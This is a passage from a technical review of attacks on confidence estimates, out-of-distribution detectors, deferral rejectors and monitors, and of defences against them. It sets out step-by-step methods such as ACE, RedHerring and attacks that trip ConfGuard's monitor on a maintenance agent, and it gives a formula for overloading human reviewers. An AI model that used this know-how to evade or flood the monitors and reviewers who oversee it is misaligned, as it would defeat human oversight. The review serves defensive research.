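In 2021, Galil and El-Yaniv tested the attack in their loan example, which lowers a model's confidence in its correct answers and raises it in its wrong ones. They called it ACE, for Attack on Confidence Estimation. It works as follows:

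1. The attacker sends an input to the target model and notes the label that it returns.
2. On a substitute model, they compute the gradient of the confidence in that label and keep only the sign of each value. An attacker with full access uses the target itself.
3. If the label is correct, they subtract ε times these signs from the input, which lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, they add the same amount.
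4. They send the altered input to the target. If the label is still the same, they use this version. If it has changed, they halve ε and repeat step 3, up to 15 times in all. If the label changes every time, they leave the input unaltered.

The attack computes the gradient only once, so it is simpler than PGD. It can also change the input less than an ordinary attack on a classifier, which has to push the input into another class. In one example, the model ended up more confident that a picture of binoculars showed a tank than it was that a picture of a real tank showed one.

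Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage with the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate on answered inputs averaged over all levels of coverage. For EfficientNetB0, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a black-box attack with a starting budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) raised this average from 6.91% to 30.09%. Accuracy stayed at 77.67% because the attack rejects any change to the image that changes the predicted label. After the halving in step 4, the average change to the image was about 7/255.

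Two reference values show how bad this is. The model is wrong on 22.33% of all images, so if it ranked its answers in random order, the error rate would be about 22.33% at every level of coverage and the area would be 223. The attacked model's confidence was therefore worse than a random ranking. The worst possible ranking puts every wrong answer first. With an overall error rate e, its area is

e + e · ln(1/e),

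which is 0.558 here, or 558 after multiplying by 1,000. With full access to the model and a budget of about 1.3/255, the attack reached 553.3. If a user then asked for only the most confident 20% of answers, nearly all of them would be wrong.

The white-box attack was also very effective with a budget of 0.0005, raising the area to 291.5. But that budget is only about an eighth of one brightness step, so saving the image in a standard file would round most of the changes away. An attacker would have to supply unrounded values directly to the model.

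In the black-box tests, the attack was stronger when the substitutes shared the target's design. With ten ResNet50 networks as substitutes and the largest budget, the area was 456.6 for a ResNet50 target and between 298 and 360 for targets of four other designs. Combining five ResNet50 networks into one target helped the defender somewhat. The area for this combined target was 381.0 with ResNet50 substitutes and 290.8 with substitutes of other designs.

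#### What happens to the rejected inputs

ACE also worked against SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output that learns which inputs to reject. One version that Galil and El-Yaniv trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 77.8% of images and misclassified 0.67% of those. Attacking the rejection output raised that error rate to 7.72%, and attacking the softmax score raised it to 8.29%.

The second figure is almost the highest possible. The network was wrong on 6.46% of all test images, and if all those errors were among the accepted images, the error rate there would be 6.46/77.8, or 8.30%. SelectiveNet had therefore correctly classified almost all the images it rejected under attack. Human reviewers given the rejected images would mostly be checking correct answers, while most of the errors were accepted without review.

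However, the experiment did not measure how many inputs an attacker can force into the fallback. Galil and El-Yaniv compared error rates at the same coverage before and after the attack, so the number of rejected images did not change. With a fixed threshold, that number would depend on how far the attack lowered confidence in correct answers and how many wrong answers it raised above the threshold.

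In ACE, the true label of each input determines whether the attacker raises or lowers the confidence. An attacker who lacks the labels can use another accurate model's predictions instead. Some attackers don't need labels at all. In the loan example, an attacker who cares only about the outcome could raise confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal. An attacker who only wants to overload reviewers can lower the confidence in every answer.

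### False flags in text moderation

Detectors of manipulated text can also produce false alarms. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) considered a website that uses one model to classify posts and a second to detect attacks on the classifier. When the second model flags a post, a human moderator reviews it. The second model looks for manipulated text rather than novel text, but its flags have the same effect as those from an OOD detector.

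RedHerring makes the detector flag a text while the classifier still labels it correctly. The attacker removes each word in turn to find the one that matters most to the classifier, then uses a language model to generate candidate words to insert next to it. The attacker looks for a candidate that triggers the detector without changing the classifier's label. If none works, they insert the one that changes the detector's score most and move on to the next most important word. The attack requires both models' confidence scores but not their weights.

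Rusert tested three detectors on news articles and three sets of film reviews. One detector, FGWS, replaces rare words with common synonyms and flags the text if the classifier's confidence falls by more than a set amount. The attack lowered FGWS's accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 62 points, and the accuracy of the other two detectors by about 39 points each. The average drop ranged from 20 to 71 points depending on the detector and the set of texts. The classifiers became slightly more accurate because the attack discards any word that would cause a misclassification.

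In one of the news tests, FGWS flagged 685 of 1,000 altered articles (68.5%), up from about 18% before the attack. The classifier labelled 673 of those correctly. The attack generally worked better on short texts, where one added word makes a larger difference.

Whether these flags are errors is debatable, since someone had altered the texts. Rusert counts them as false because the meaning and the classifier's answer stayed the same. Three people who judged 40 of the altered texts agreed with the detector only 41% of the time, compared with 87% for unaltered texts. They also agreed only moderately with one another, so this is weak evidence about how professional moderators would react. But a moderator has to read a flagged post, so the flags add work whether or not they count as errors.

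Rusert also tested a simple defence that ignores the detector's flag when the classifier is very confident. On the news articles, this raised the share of RedHerring texts that FGWS correctly left unflagged from 34.9% to 82.6%, but lowered the share of texts altered to fool the classifier that it caught from 96.8% to 88.9%. The defence relies on RedHerring leaving the classifier's confidence high, so an attacker who also lowered that confidence, as ACE does for images, might get around it. Retraining one of the detectors on RedHerring texts helped less, improving its accuracy under a new attack by 5 to 9 points.

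False alarms in language model safeguards can also deny service to legitimate users. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that an attacker able to tamper with other people's requests could make one safeguard model block more than 97% of those requests. The fallback here is a refusal, so the attack harms the user immediately, even if no reviewer ever sees the request.

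### Sending cases to the wrong expert

Some systems have several fallbacks and choose among them. In learning to defer, a model called a rejector scores each possible decision-maker, which may include the main AI model, other models and human specialists, and passes the input to the one with the highest score. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked this choice in two ways. One attack changes the input so that the rejector assigns it poorly. The other steers the input to a particular expert, for instance a specialist who is paid per case and shares the money with the attacker. Steering could also overload that expert.

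Their defence, SARD, trains the rejector to keep its preferences stable when the input changes slightly. For an input x and a decision-maker j, let Δ(x, j) be the list of gaps between j's score and the score of every other option. The training loss for j is

Φ(r/ρ, x, j) + ν · max ‖Δ(x′, j) − Δ(x, j)‖.

The first term is an ordinary classification loss on the rejector's scores r, divided by a constant ρ. The second is the largest change in the gaps that any allowed alteration x′ can cause, and the constant ν sets its weight. Training sums these losses over all options and gives option j more weight when the other options would do badly on that input.

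The table compares SARD with earlier methods on three tasks. The last column gives the worst result among the attacks that steer inputs to a chosen expert.

| Task | Method | No attack | Attack for poor assignment | Steering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | Earlier method | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| | SARD | 67.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| House prices, error (lower is better) | Earlier method | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
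| | SARD | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Finding objects in photographs, average precision | Earlier method | 44.4 | 9.7 | 17.4 |
| | SARD | 43.9 | 39.0 | 39.5 |

The defence's trade-off is clearest in the first task, where SARD lost 5.8 points of accuracy without an attack and gained 32.6 points under the attack meant to cause poor assignment. The steering attack harmed the earlier method most when it sent images to an expert that Montreuil and colleagues had deliberately made weak. An attacker who knows which reviewer is least reliable could likewise steer inputs to that reviewer.

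These tests assume that the altered input misleads only the rejector and that every expert still answers as if the input were unaltered. This is reasonable for a doctor looking at an image with invisible changes, but less so for another neural network. The main results also measure the quality of the final answers, not how many cases reach each expert, and an expert in the experiment could receive far too many cases and still answer each one correctly. SARD has a mathematical guarantee that, under certain assumptions, minimizing its training loss also leads towards the best assignment under attack. The guarantee does not certify that any particular input will reach the right expert.

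### A maintenance agent that can be forced to stop

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) provides one of the clearest measurements of a triggering attack, in an industrial maintenance system. A neural network reads an engine's sensors and predicts how many operating cycles the engine has left, and a language-model agent uses the prediction to decide whether to order maintenance. The tests used simulated jet-engine data, and the attacker could change the sensor readings by a limited amount.

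It was much easier to make an engine appear close to failure than to make it appear healthy. PGD's median shift was 67.0 cycles towards failure and 8.8 cycles the other way. A single fixed change, applied to all the readings, lowered the predicted remaining life by 65.3 cycles on average. Without any defence, this change led to needless maintenance orders on 70.2% of the readings from healthy engines. The imbalance may be partly due to the training data, in which remaining life was capped at 125 cycles, so predictions for healthy engines had little room to rise. The imbalance may therefore not hold for other models.

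These false alarms are maintenance orders rather than referrals to a human. ConfGuard tries to stop them with a monitor that checks whether a prediction is physically plausible. An engine can use up only one cycle of life per cycle of operation, so a prediction that drops much faster than that is suspicious. The monitor compares each new prediction with recent ones it accepted for the same engine. If the difference is too large, the agent makes no decision and a human planner takes over.

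On unaltered test data, the monitor sent 2.7% of readings to a planner. Under the fixed attack, it sent about 94% of the readings from healthy engines to a planner, which reduced needless orders to 0.6% of those readings. A Mahalanobis detector on the same sensor data flagged every attacked reading. Both results help prevent wrong decisions, but they would also serve an attacker who wants to overload the planners.

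Arunkumar and colleagues then tested that aim directly by optimizing a change to the sensor readings to trip the monitor as often as possible. The change stopped the agent from deciding in 96.1% of cases. They estimated that each referral cost $45, for half an hour of a planner's time. The attack therefore raised the cost of referrals from $3.60 to about $43 per decision, and the planners did no useful maintenance work in return.

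ConfGuard's false-alarm guarantee does not cover this attack. Operators can cap the expected share of unaltered readings that the monitor refers to a planner at, say, 5%. The guarantee assumes that new engines behave like those in the calibration data, and an attacker breaks that assumption.

A more sensitive monitor would be easier to set off on purpose. In a version that looked at only five earlier readings, raising the limit from 5% to 20% lowered the allowed sudden drop from 18.2 cycles to 10.8, so a smaller change to the readings would trip the monitor. This also gave an attacker less room to mislead the agent unnoticed, but the expected cost of referring unaltered readings rose from $1.33 to $7.44 per decision.

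Arunkumar and colleagues had no tested defence against forced referrals. They pointed out that such an attack is easy to notice because it raises the referral rate across all engines far above normal. They suggested limiting referrals from each engine and adding an alarm based on the overall rate. A limit would protect the planners' time, but the operator would still have to decide what the agent should do with a suspicious reading once an engine reaches its limit.

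### How a few altered inputs can overload reviewers

A modest attack can exceed a review team's capacity. In an invented example, a system receives 10,000 inputs a day and flags 5% of them, so reviewers get 500 cases. They can handle 800. An attacker alters 400 ordinary inputs and gets 90% of them flagged.

The other 9,600 inputs produce 480 referrals at the usual rate, and the altered inputs produce 360. The total rises from 500 to 840, which is 40 more than the reviewers can handle. The increase is 340 rather than 360 because the system would have flagged about 20 of the 400 altered inputs anyway.

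For N inputs a day, a normal referral rate f, m altered inputs and a success rate s, the number of referrals is

R = fN + (s − f)m.

The attacker exceeds a capacity of C when m is greater than (C − fN)/(s − f). In this example, the threshold is 300/0.85, so 353 altered inputs are enough, or about 3.5% of the day's traffic. If a better detector cut the success rate to 50%, the attacker would need 667. Spare capacity matters just as much. At the original success rate, 118 altered inputs would overload a team that could handle only 600 cases.

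At ConfGuard's price of $45 per referral, the extra 340 cases would cost $15,300 a day. Without more reviewers, the backlog grows by 40 cases a day and reaches 1,200 after 30 days, which is a day and a half of work for the whole team. The attacker's inputs make up 360 of the 840 cases, so reviewers spend about 43% of their time on them.

The operator might instead lower the threshold so that fewer inputs reach the reviewers, which can help an attacker trying to evade the detector. If the altered inputs score far below the threshold, a small reduction leaves them in the queue and releases unaltered inputs that score just below the old threshold. Some of those may be novel inputs that the detector had only narrowly caught. An attacker could use one set of inputs to provoke the change and then send others that the lower threshold lets through.

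The example assumes that the attacker can alter 400 inputs a day without being blocked. If all 400 come from one account, the operator can limit that account's submissions or review them together. The attack is harder to stop if the attacker can tamper with inputs from many legitimate users.

### Why there is less evidence than for evasion

Researchers have often defined an attack on a detector only as an attempt to evade it. Even Stoica and colleagues, who tested both evading the detector and setting it off, describe an adversarial attack in their review of earlier work as an attempt to get a novel input accepted. Zhang and colleagues found that most research on attacks against language models similarly concerns harmful requests that get past a safeguard. Montreuil and colleagues believed their 2025 study was the first to examine attacks on learning to defer.

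One likely reason is that a false alarm seems safer than a missed detection, because the system hands the case to a human or stops instead of acting on a wrong answer. This assumes that the human has time to review the case and that stopping does no harm.

The available experiments also differ in what they measure. Stoica and colleagues tested OOD detectors directly, but on small images, with full access to the model, and without reporting how many familiar images fell below a fixed threshold. The ACE results concern the ranking of answers by confidence. RedHerring and ConfGuard report how often the attack raised a flag, but RedHerring's detectors look for manipulation and ConfGuard's monitor checks predictions against the physics of an engine. Their success rates may not apply to an OOD detector for medical images or bank transactions.

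Some attacks set off the fallback without altering the inputs. Rabanser describes 2023 work by Tobias Lorenz and colleagues (not the group that compared 16 detectors) on systems that answer only when they can prove that small changes to the input would not affect the prediction. An attacker who tampers with the training data can make this proof fail for many inputs, which then go to the fallback. An operator who tests only for altered inputs would miss this attack.

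None of these experiments sent the flagged cases to a working review team, so they don't show how quickly reviewers would recognise an attack, or whether a long run of false alarms would make them more likely to approve a genuinely novel input without looking closely.

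## Detectors trained to withstand attack

Developers usually harden a detector through adversarial training, in which they attack the training inputs and teach the network to give the right answer anyway. A classifier needs only familiar images for this, but an OOD detector also has to learn how to treat novel inputs. Most developers therefore add outliers, images of other things that stand in for the novel inputs the detector will receive later.

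Training on unaltered outliers gives a detector almost no protection against attack. Outlier exposure, an earlier method, trains a classifier to spread its probabilities evenly over all classes on outliers. When Chen and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10, it accepted 3.7% of unaltered novel images but 99.9% of those altered with PGD at 8/255.

### ATOM: attacking hard outliers

Chen and colleagues designed ATOM to protect against evasion. It gives the classifier one extra class for outliers, so a network with K familiar classes has K + 1 outputs. The detector's score is S(x) = 1 − pₖ₊₁(x), where k = K, or one minus the probability of the outlier class. Training minimises

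E[−log p_y(x)] + λ · E[max −log p_outlier(x′ + δ)].

The first average runs over familiar images x with their correct labels y. The second runs over outliers x′, and the maximum is over all changes δ within the budget. Chen and colleagues set λ to 1 and searched for the worst δ with PGD. They attacked only half of each batch so that the detector would still work on unaltered images. The first term contains no attack, so the network is never trained on familiar images altered to look novel.

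ATOM also selects its outliers. A network soon learns to recognise most random outliers, and these then teach it little about where to draw the boundary. Before each round of training on CIFAR-10, ATOM therefore does the following:

1. It draws 400,000 random images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web.
2. It scores them with the current network and sorts them, starting with those that look most familiar.
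3. It skips the first 50,000 and trains on the next 100,000.

Selecting outliers and including attacks in training both mattered. In Chen and colleagues' own test at 8/255, ATOM accepted 20.6% of the attacked novel images. It accepted about 44% when the outliers were chosen at random, and 99.9% when the outliers were selected but training included no attacks.

ATOM also accepted only 25.3% of novel images under the attack that picks the most effective of 75 corrupted copies of each image, although its training included no corruptions. On CIFAR-100, however, it accepted 93.2% of novel images under the corruption attack, compared with 38.7% under PGD.

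### ALOE: attacking both kinds of image

ALOE, by the same team, attacks familiar images as well. It keeps the ordinary K classes and minimises

E[max −log p_y(x + δ)] + λ · E[max −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′ + δ)].

The second term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, the loss is then 2.30, compared with 4.15 when one class has a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. Training therefore pushes the network towards low confidence on outliers, even under attack, so an ordinary score such as the largest softmax probability can separate them from familiar images.

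The attack in the first term differs slightly from a real triggering attack, which tries to lower the classifier's confidence in every class. The first term's attack looks for a change that makes the classifier wrong, and the most damaging change may make it very confident that a dog is a cat. That image would still pass the detector. Training that made the correct class highly probable under every allowed change would stop both attacks, but adversarial training rarely achieves this.

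Chen and colleagues found that ALOE did better than two simpler versions. Both versions trained on attacked familiar images, but one used no outliers and the other left its outliers unaltered. The team reported that ALOE improved AUROC under attack by 58.4% on CIFAR-10 and 46.6% on CIFAR-100, but the attacker in these tests could change each pixel value by only 1/255.

### The 2022 re-test

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested whether such defences held at a budget of 8/255 when the attack followed the gradient of the detector's score. They retrained the earlier defences for this budget, except ATOM, which they tested in a separate comparison. They used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and averaged the results over eight sets of novel images, including handwritten digits, birds, flowers and scenes.

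They attacked only the familiar images (triggering), then only the novel ones (evasion), then both. The table gives the AUROC for seven detectors, including their own, ATD.

| Detector | No attack | Familiar attacked | Novel attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, softmax score | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Vision Transformer, Mahalanobis score | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
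| Adversarially trained classifier, softmax score | 0.735 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.174 |
| OSAD, softmax score | 0.698 | 0.411 | 0.407 | 0.154 |
| ALOE, softmax score | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

Every detector in the table except ATD did worse than chance when both kinds of image were attacked. When only one kind was attacked, ATD and ALOE were the only detectors to stay above 0.5 in both cases, though ALOE barely did so for evasion. The two Vision Transformer detectors were among the best without an attack but had the lowest scores when both kinds were attacked.

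ATOM's AUROC under a triggering attack was only 0.156, which reflects its training, which included attacked outliers but not attacked familiar images. In Chen and colleagues' own test, ATOM accepted 1.7% of unaltered novel images at the usual threshold. If it accepted a similar share of novel images in the triggering test, an AUROC of 0.156 would mean it flagged at least 84% of the attacked familiar images. An operator who installed ATOM to stop evasion would have a detector that an attacker could easily set off.

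ATOM also did much worse against evasion in the re-test than in its developers' test, where its AUROC under attack was 0.889. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-100, where its AUROC was 0.728 in the re-test and 0.880 in the original. The re-test used a different mix of novel images and 100 steps of PGD rather than 40, but the published results do not show which of the differences mattered most.

The column for both attacks is useful even though a single attacker usually wants one outcome, because a deployed detector has one threshold that has to work against both kinds of attacker. Suppose a familiar image scores 10, a novel one scores 4, and an attacker can move any score by 4 points. If only the familiar image is attacked, its score falls to 6, still above 4. If only the novel image is attacked, its score rises to 8, still below 10. The AUROC is perfect in both cases. Yet with a threshold of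 7, both attacks succeed, because the detector flags the familiar image at 6 and accepts the novel one at 8. When both images are attacked, the novel one outscores the familiar one, so the AUROC falls and reveals the problem.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues developed ATD, so they had an interest in showing that earlier methods were weak, but their test settings did not favour ATD. They attacked ATD and ATOM with 100 steps of PGD and the other detectors with only ten. A stronger attack could only have lowered the other detectors' results further.

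### Why attacks on the classifier gave the wrong answer

OSAD shows how a defence can look strong because the attack used to test it has the wrong target. Shao and colleagues trained this detector in 2020 without outliers. They added layers that remove noise from the network's features, trained the network to reconstruct a clean image from an attacked one, and gave it an extra task that involved recognising transformed images. They tested it on images altered to mislead the classifier rather than the detector.

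Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran both attacks on the same OSAD model. The detector's AUROC was 0.813 when the attack targeted the classifier, but 0.544, close to chance, when it targeted the detector's score. Both attacks altered only familiar images. When they attacked novel images as well, the AUROC was 0.251.

The classifier's accuracy showed the opposite pattern, falling to 41.9% when the attack targeted the classifier but staying at 77.7% when the attack targeted the detector.

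An attack on the classifier is meant to change the label, and it can succeed while the image still looks familiar to the detector. If the classifier confidently labels an attacked photograph of a dog as "cat", the softmax score stays high and the detector correctly accepts the image. The test counts this as a success for the defence, although the attacker never tried to lower the score. This kind of attack also has no natural equivalent for novel images, because they have no correct class for the attacker to move them away from.

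In the same comparison, ATD had an AUROC of 0.918 under the classifier attack and 0.837 under the detector attack. Testing only the classifier attack would therefore have understated the difference between the two defences as about 0.11 instead of 0.29.

### ATD: a separate network for the decision

ATD stands for Adversarially Trained Discriminator. The discriminator is a small network used only to separate familiar inputs from novel ones. It takes an image's features from a classifier that has already been adversarially trained and returns a number D between 0 and 1, with high values for familiar images.

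A second network, the generator, turns random numbers into artificial feature vectors and tries to make the discriminator accept them as familiar. The two networks train against each other. The discriminator maximises the following sum, and the generator tries to lower its last term:

E[log min D(f(x + δ))] + α · E[log(1 − max D(f(x′ + δ)))] + (1 − α) · E[log(1 − D(G(u)))].

Here f produces the features, x is a familiar image, x′ is an outlier and G(u) is an artificial feature vector made from random numbers u. The minimum in the first term is a triggering attack on the discriminator, and the maximum in the second is an evasion attack. Unlike ALOE, ATD therefore trains on both attacks against the score it uses when deployed. Azizmalayeri and colleagues took their real outliers from Food-101, a set of food photographs, and set α to 0.5.

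The third term has no attack because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator. In a version that generated whole images, also attacking those images slightly lowered the AUROC with both sides under attack, from 0.560 to 0.546. Generating features worked better than generating images, probably because a feature vector is much shorter and easier to imitate.

Most of ATD's protection comes from the feature extractor, because a discriminator can do little if an attacker can move an image's features almost anywhere. Replacing the hardened extractor with an ordinary network cut the AUROC from 0.693 to 0.029 when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images were attacked. Keeping the hardened extractor but training the discriminator without attacks still gave 0.511.

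The team also checked whether PGD had failed only because ATD's gradients were unreliable. They computed single-step changes on seven other detectors and applied them to ATD. Its AUROC stayed between 0.865 and 0.928 when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs were altered. If these transferred attacks had worked better than a direct one, that would have suggested unreliable gradients. They worked much less well, so the check found no sign of the problem.

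### AROS: pulling altered features back

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) designed AROS to undo an attack's effect on the features before the detector makes its decision. They presented the method at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*.

Mirzaei and Mathis train a detector without outlier images. They first adversarially train a classifier on familiar images and use it to extract features. They then fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and sample artificial outliers from its low-probability region. The final stages of the detector learn to separate the real features from the artificial ones.

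The main new part is a neural ordinary differential equation, a network layer that moves a feature vector z over time according to dz/dt = h(z). Training shapes h so that familiar and novel features settle at different resting points. A resting point is stable if features that start nearby stay close to it, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. These definitions come from Aleksandr Lyapunov's stability theory.

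The one-dimensional equation dz/dt = −2(z − 1) has a resting point at z = 1. After time t, a shift away from that point is multiplied by e^(−2t). AROS runs its own equation for a time of 5, which in this example would reduce a shift of 0.5 to about 0.00002.

With many features, the behaviour near a resting point depends on the matrix J, which describes how each component of h responds to each feature. The point is asymptotically stable if every eigenvalue of J has a negative real part. Checking eigenvalues during training is expensive, so AROS uses a simpler condition that guarantees this: every diagonal entry must be negative and larger in size than all the other entries in its row combined. The training loss is

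CE + γ₁‖h(z)‖ + γ₂ exp(Σᵢ Jᵢᵢ) + γ₃ exp(Σᵢ(−|Jᵢᵢ| + Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Jᵢⱼ|)).

CE is the classification loss for telling familiar features from artificial novel ones. The second term keeps training features near resting points, where h(z) is zero. The third makes the diagonal entries negative, and the fourth makes them dominate their rows. Mirzaei and Mathis print a minus sign before the sum in the third term, but that would reward positive entries. The sign here follows their explanation of the term instead. A last layer with orthogonal weights keeps the resting points for familiar and novel inputs far apart.

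The theory guarantees a return only from some neighbourhood of the resting point, which may be small, so it does not establish how large a change the detector can withstand. If an attack moves a novel image's features close to a familiar resting point, the equation will move them the rest of the way.

#### Results and settings

Mirzaei and Mathis attacked both familiar and novel images. They ran PGD on the detector's score for 1,000 steps at 8/255 from ten random starting points. The table shows results with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data, a harder task than the 2022 mix because the two sets look alike. It includes *RODEO* (2025), which uses CLIP and an image generator to create outliers similar to the familiar images.

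| Detector | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, both attacked | FPR95, no attack | FPR95, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 0.942 | 0.016 | 24.0% | 96.4% |
| ALOE | 0.788 | 0.161 | 38.6% | 89.2% |
| ATD | 0.820 | 0.371 | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| RODEO | 0.756 | 0.378 | 42.9% | 81.3% |
| AROS | 0.882 | 0.801 | 39.3% | 45.2% |

AROS was the only detector to stay above chance. It still accepted 45.2% of the attacked novel images, at a threshold recalculated to accept 95% of the attacked familiar ones. A system with a fixed threshold would accept fewer of these novel images but flag more than 5% of the attacked familiar images.

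AROS also did well against other attacks on the same pair. Its AUROC was 0.789 under AutoAttack, a set of attack methods, and 0.764 under a version that adapts its search to the defence. Under PGD at 16/255, it was 0.703. But RODEO did better than AROS when the novel data were photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes from the LSUN collection, with an AUROC under attack of 0.851 compared with 0.824.

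The averages that Mirzaei and Mathis report for the earlier methods are less reliable. For each of ALOE and ATD, their table lists identical results on two scene collections whether the familiar data are CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which looks like a copying error. Mirzaei also co-wrote RODEO with Azizmalayeri and other developers of ATD, so the low ATD result does not come from a fully independent test.

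#### Could the differential equation be hiding the gradient?

A detector can appear robust because the attacker's gradient is misleading. In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) found this problem in image classifiers that used stable differential equations. Without adversarial training, a network with one such layer correctly classified 62.4% of images under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 45.2% for an adversarially trained network without the layer.

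The unexpected result came from the way the computer solved the equation. Some solvers adjust their step size as they go, which made the gradients less useful to PGD. This did not hinder attacks that need no gradient or use a more reliable one. DOPRI5, one of the solvers with this effect, belongs to the same fifth-order Runge–Kutta family as the solver in AROS.

The component tests of AROS give some reason to suspect a similar effect. When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced the stability loss with an ordinary classification loss, AUROC under attack fell from 0.801 to 0.176. When they kept the stability loss but used a feature extractor without adversarial training, AUROC was still 0.567. ATD's AUROC had fallen to 0.029 with an ordinary extractor, though on different novel images. Almost all of AROS's measured protection therefore depends on the stability loss, which could also mislead PGD.

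Two other results, however, make a simple failure of PGD less likely. AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free random search of Square Attack, lowered AUROC only slightly below the PGD result. Three attacks that transferred changes from other models, at 16/255, left AUROC between 0.823 and 0.847. But random search and transferred attacks are often weaker than a well-designed attack with full access.

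In a more direct test, the attacker would avoid the equation by altering a novel image until the feature extractor gives it nearly the same features as a familiar one. Everything after the extractor would then produce similar outputs for both images, however stable the resting points are. This attack needs only the gradient through the extractor, which is an ordinary network.

### The sharpness-aware defence of 2025

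*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, August 2025) presents a method called SaGD. Like AROS, it needs no outliers. It trains on attacked familiar images and aims for tight groups of features that remain recognisable under attack.

SaGD arranges the features in two curved spaces. One is the surface of a sphere, where the loss pulls images of the same class together and pushes the centres of different classes apart. The other is a hyperbolic space, which suits data with nested categories. The final score is the nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues.

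The "sharpness" in the name refers to the training loss. Adversarial training can leave a network in a place where a small change to its weights θ greatly increases the loss L. SaGD tries to reduce

max L(θ + v) − L(θ), over all changes v of size at most ρ.

In ordinary flat space, each training step first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. SaGD adapts this procedure to its curved spaces. It generates the attacks used in training with Jitter, which rescales the classifier's outputs and adds random noise to the attack's objective.

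Li and colleagues tested five attacks at 8/255, each with ten steps of size 2/255. On CIFAR-10, PGD lowered SaGD's AUROC from 0.958 to 0.947 and raised its FPR95 only from 22.5% to 28.7%. Under AutoAttack, SaGD's AUROC was 0.930, compared with 0.839 for ATD. Taken at face value, these are the best results of any defence here.

But the attacks probably did not target the detector's score. Li and colleagues took them from TorchAttacks, a toolbox whose standard attacks target a classifier, and they do not mention the nearest-neighbour score when describing their set-up. The results also suggest this, because SaGD's AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.873 without an attack to 0.881 under PGD. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so an effective attack on the score should never improve detection.

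The undefended detectors also did unusually well. ODIN's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.552 under PGD, with both familiar and novel images attacked. Stoica and colleagues used the same type of network and the same budget but guided the attack with the detector's score, and ODIN's AUROC fell to 0.056 even though they attacked only the novel images. SaGD's figures therefore show that it copes well with images altered to mislead a classifier, but not how well it would withstand someone trying to evade it or set it off.

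Removing the sharpness-aware step lowered SaGD's average AUROC only from 0.948 to 0.945, although FPR95 rose from 27.7% to 32.4%. Replacing Jitter with PGD as the training attack had a much larger effect. AUROC fell to 0.603 even on unaltered images, so small differences in the training procedure can determine whether the detector works at all.

### How the test changes the result

Several evaluations have tested ATOM and ATD at the same attack budget of 8/255. The table gives their AUROC under attack, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

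| Test | Images attacked | Novel images | PGD steps | ATOM | ATD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Novel only | Six collections | 40 | 0.889 | – |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | Both | Eight collections | 100 | 0.067 | 0.693 |
| Mirzaei and Mathis | Both | CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.371 |
| Li and colleagues | Both | Six collections | 10 | 0.726 | 0.796 |

Li and colleagues did not help develop ATOM or ATD, so their re-test is the most independent of these, but it also used the weakest attack. The results differ most for ATOM, whose AUROC was 0.726 in their re-test and below 0.1 in the other two that attacked both kinds of image.

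A detector's measured robustness also depends on which novel images it is tested on. In Mirzaei and Mathis's tests, ATD's AUROC under attack was 0.681 on the LSUN scenes, 0.390 on house numbers and 0.371 on CIFAR-100. They point out that the earlier average included easy sets such as handwritten digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10. A single average can hide poor results on the kind of novel images an attacker would choose.

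### What the protection costs

The hardened detectors are usually worse when nobody attacks them. In the 2022 re-test, ATD's AUROC on unaltered images was 0.943, against 0.995 for the Vision Transformer with the Mahalanobis score. With ordinary adversarial training, the softmax score reached only 0.735. Without an attack, AROS averaged 0.820 over 15 pairs of familiar and novel data, while ATOM averaged 0.914.

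Weaker detection on unaltered images affects an operator every day, even if no attacker ever appears. Mirzaei and Mathis reduced this loss by starting from a network already adversarially trained on ImageNet. With a Vision Transformer of this kind, AROS's AUROC on unaltered CIFAR images rose from 0.882 to 0.943, but its AUROC under attack fell from 0.801 to 0.716. Choosing between the two versions requires a guess about how often attacks will happen and how much damage they would do.

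#### Dependence on the chosen outliers

Training on outliers protects best against novel inputs that resemble those outliers. Mirzaei and Mathis explain why with a one-dimensional example. Suppose familiar inputs have feature values from 0 to 9, novel inputs start at 11, and an attacker can move any value by up to 1. A cut-off at 10 withstands every attack, because no attack can move a familiar or novel input past 10.

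Suppose instead that the outliers used in training all lie above 15. Any cut-off from 10 to 14 separates them perfectly from the familiar inputs, even under attack, so training does not favour 10 over the others. If the cut-off ends up at 14, the detector accepts unaltered novel inputs from 11 to 14, and an attacker can get those up to 15 accepted as well. The developers would see no errors on their training data.

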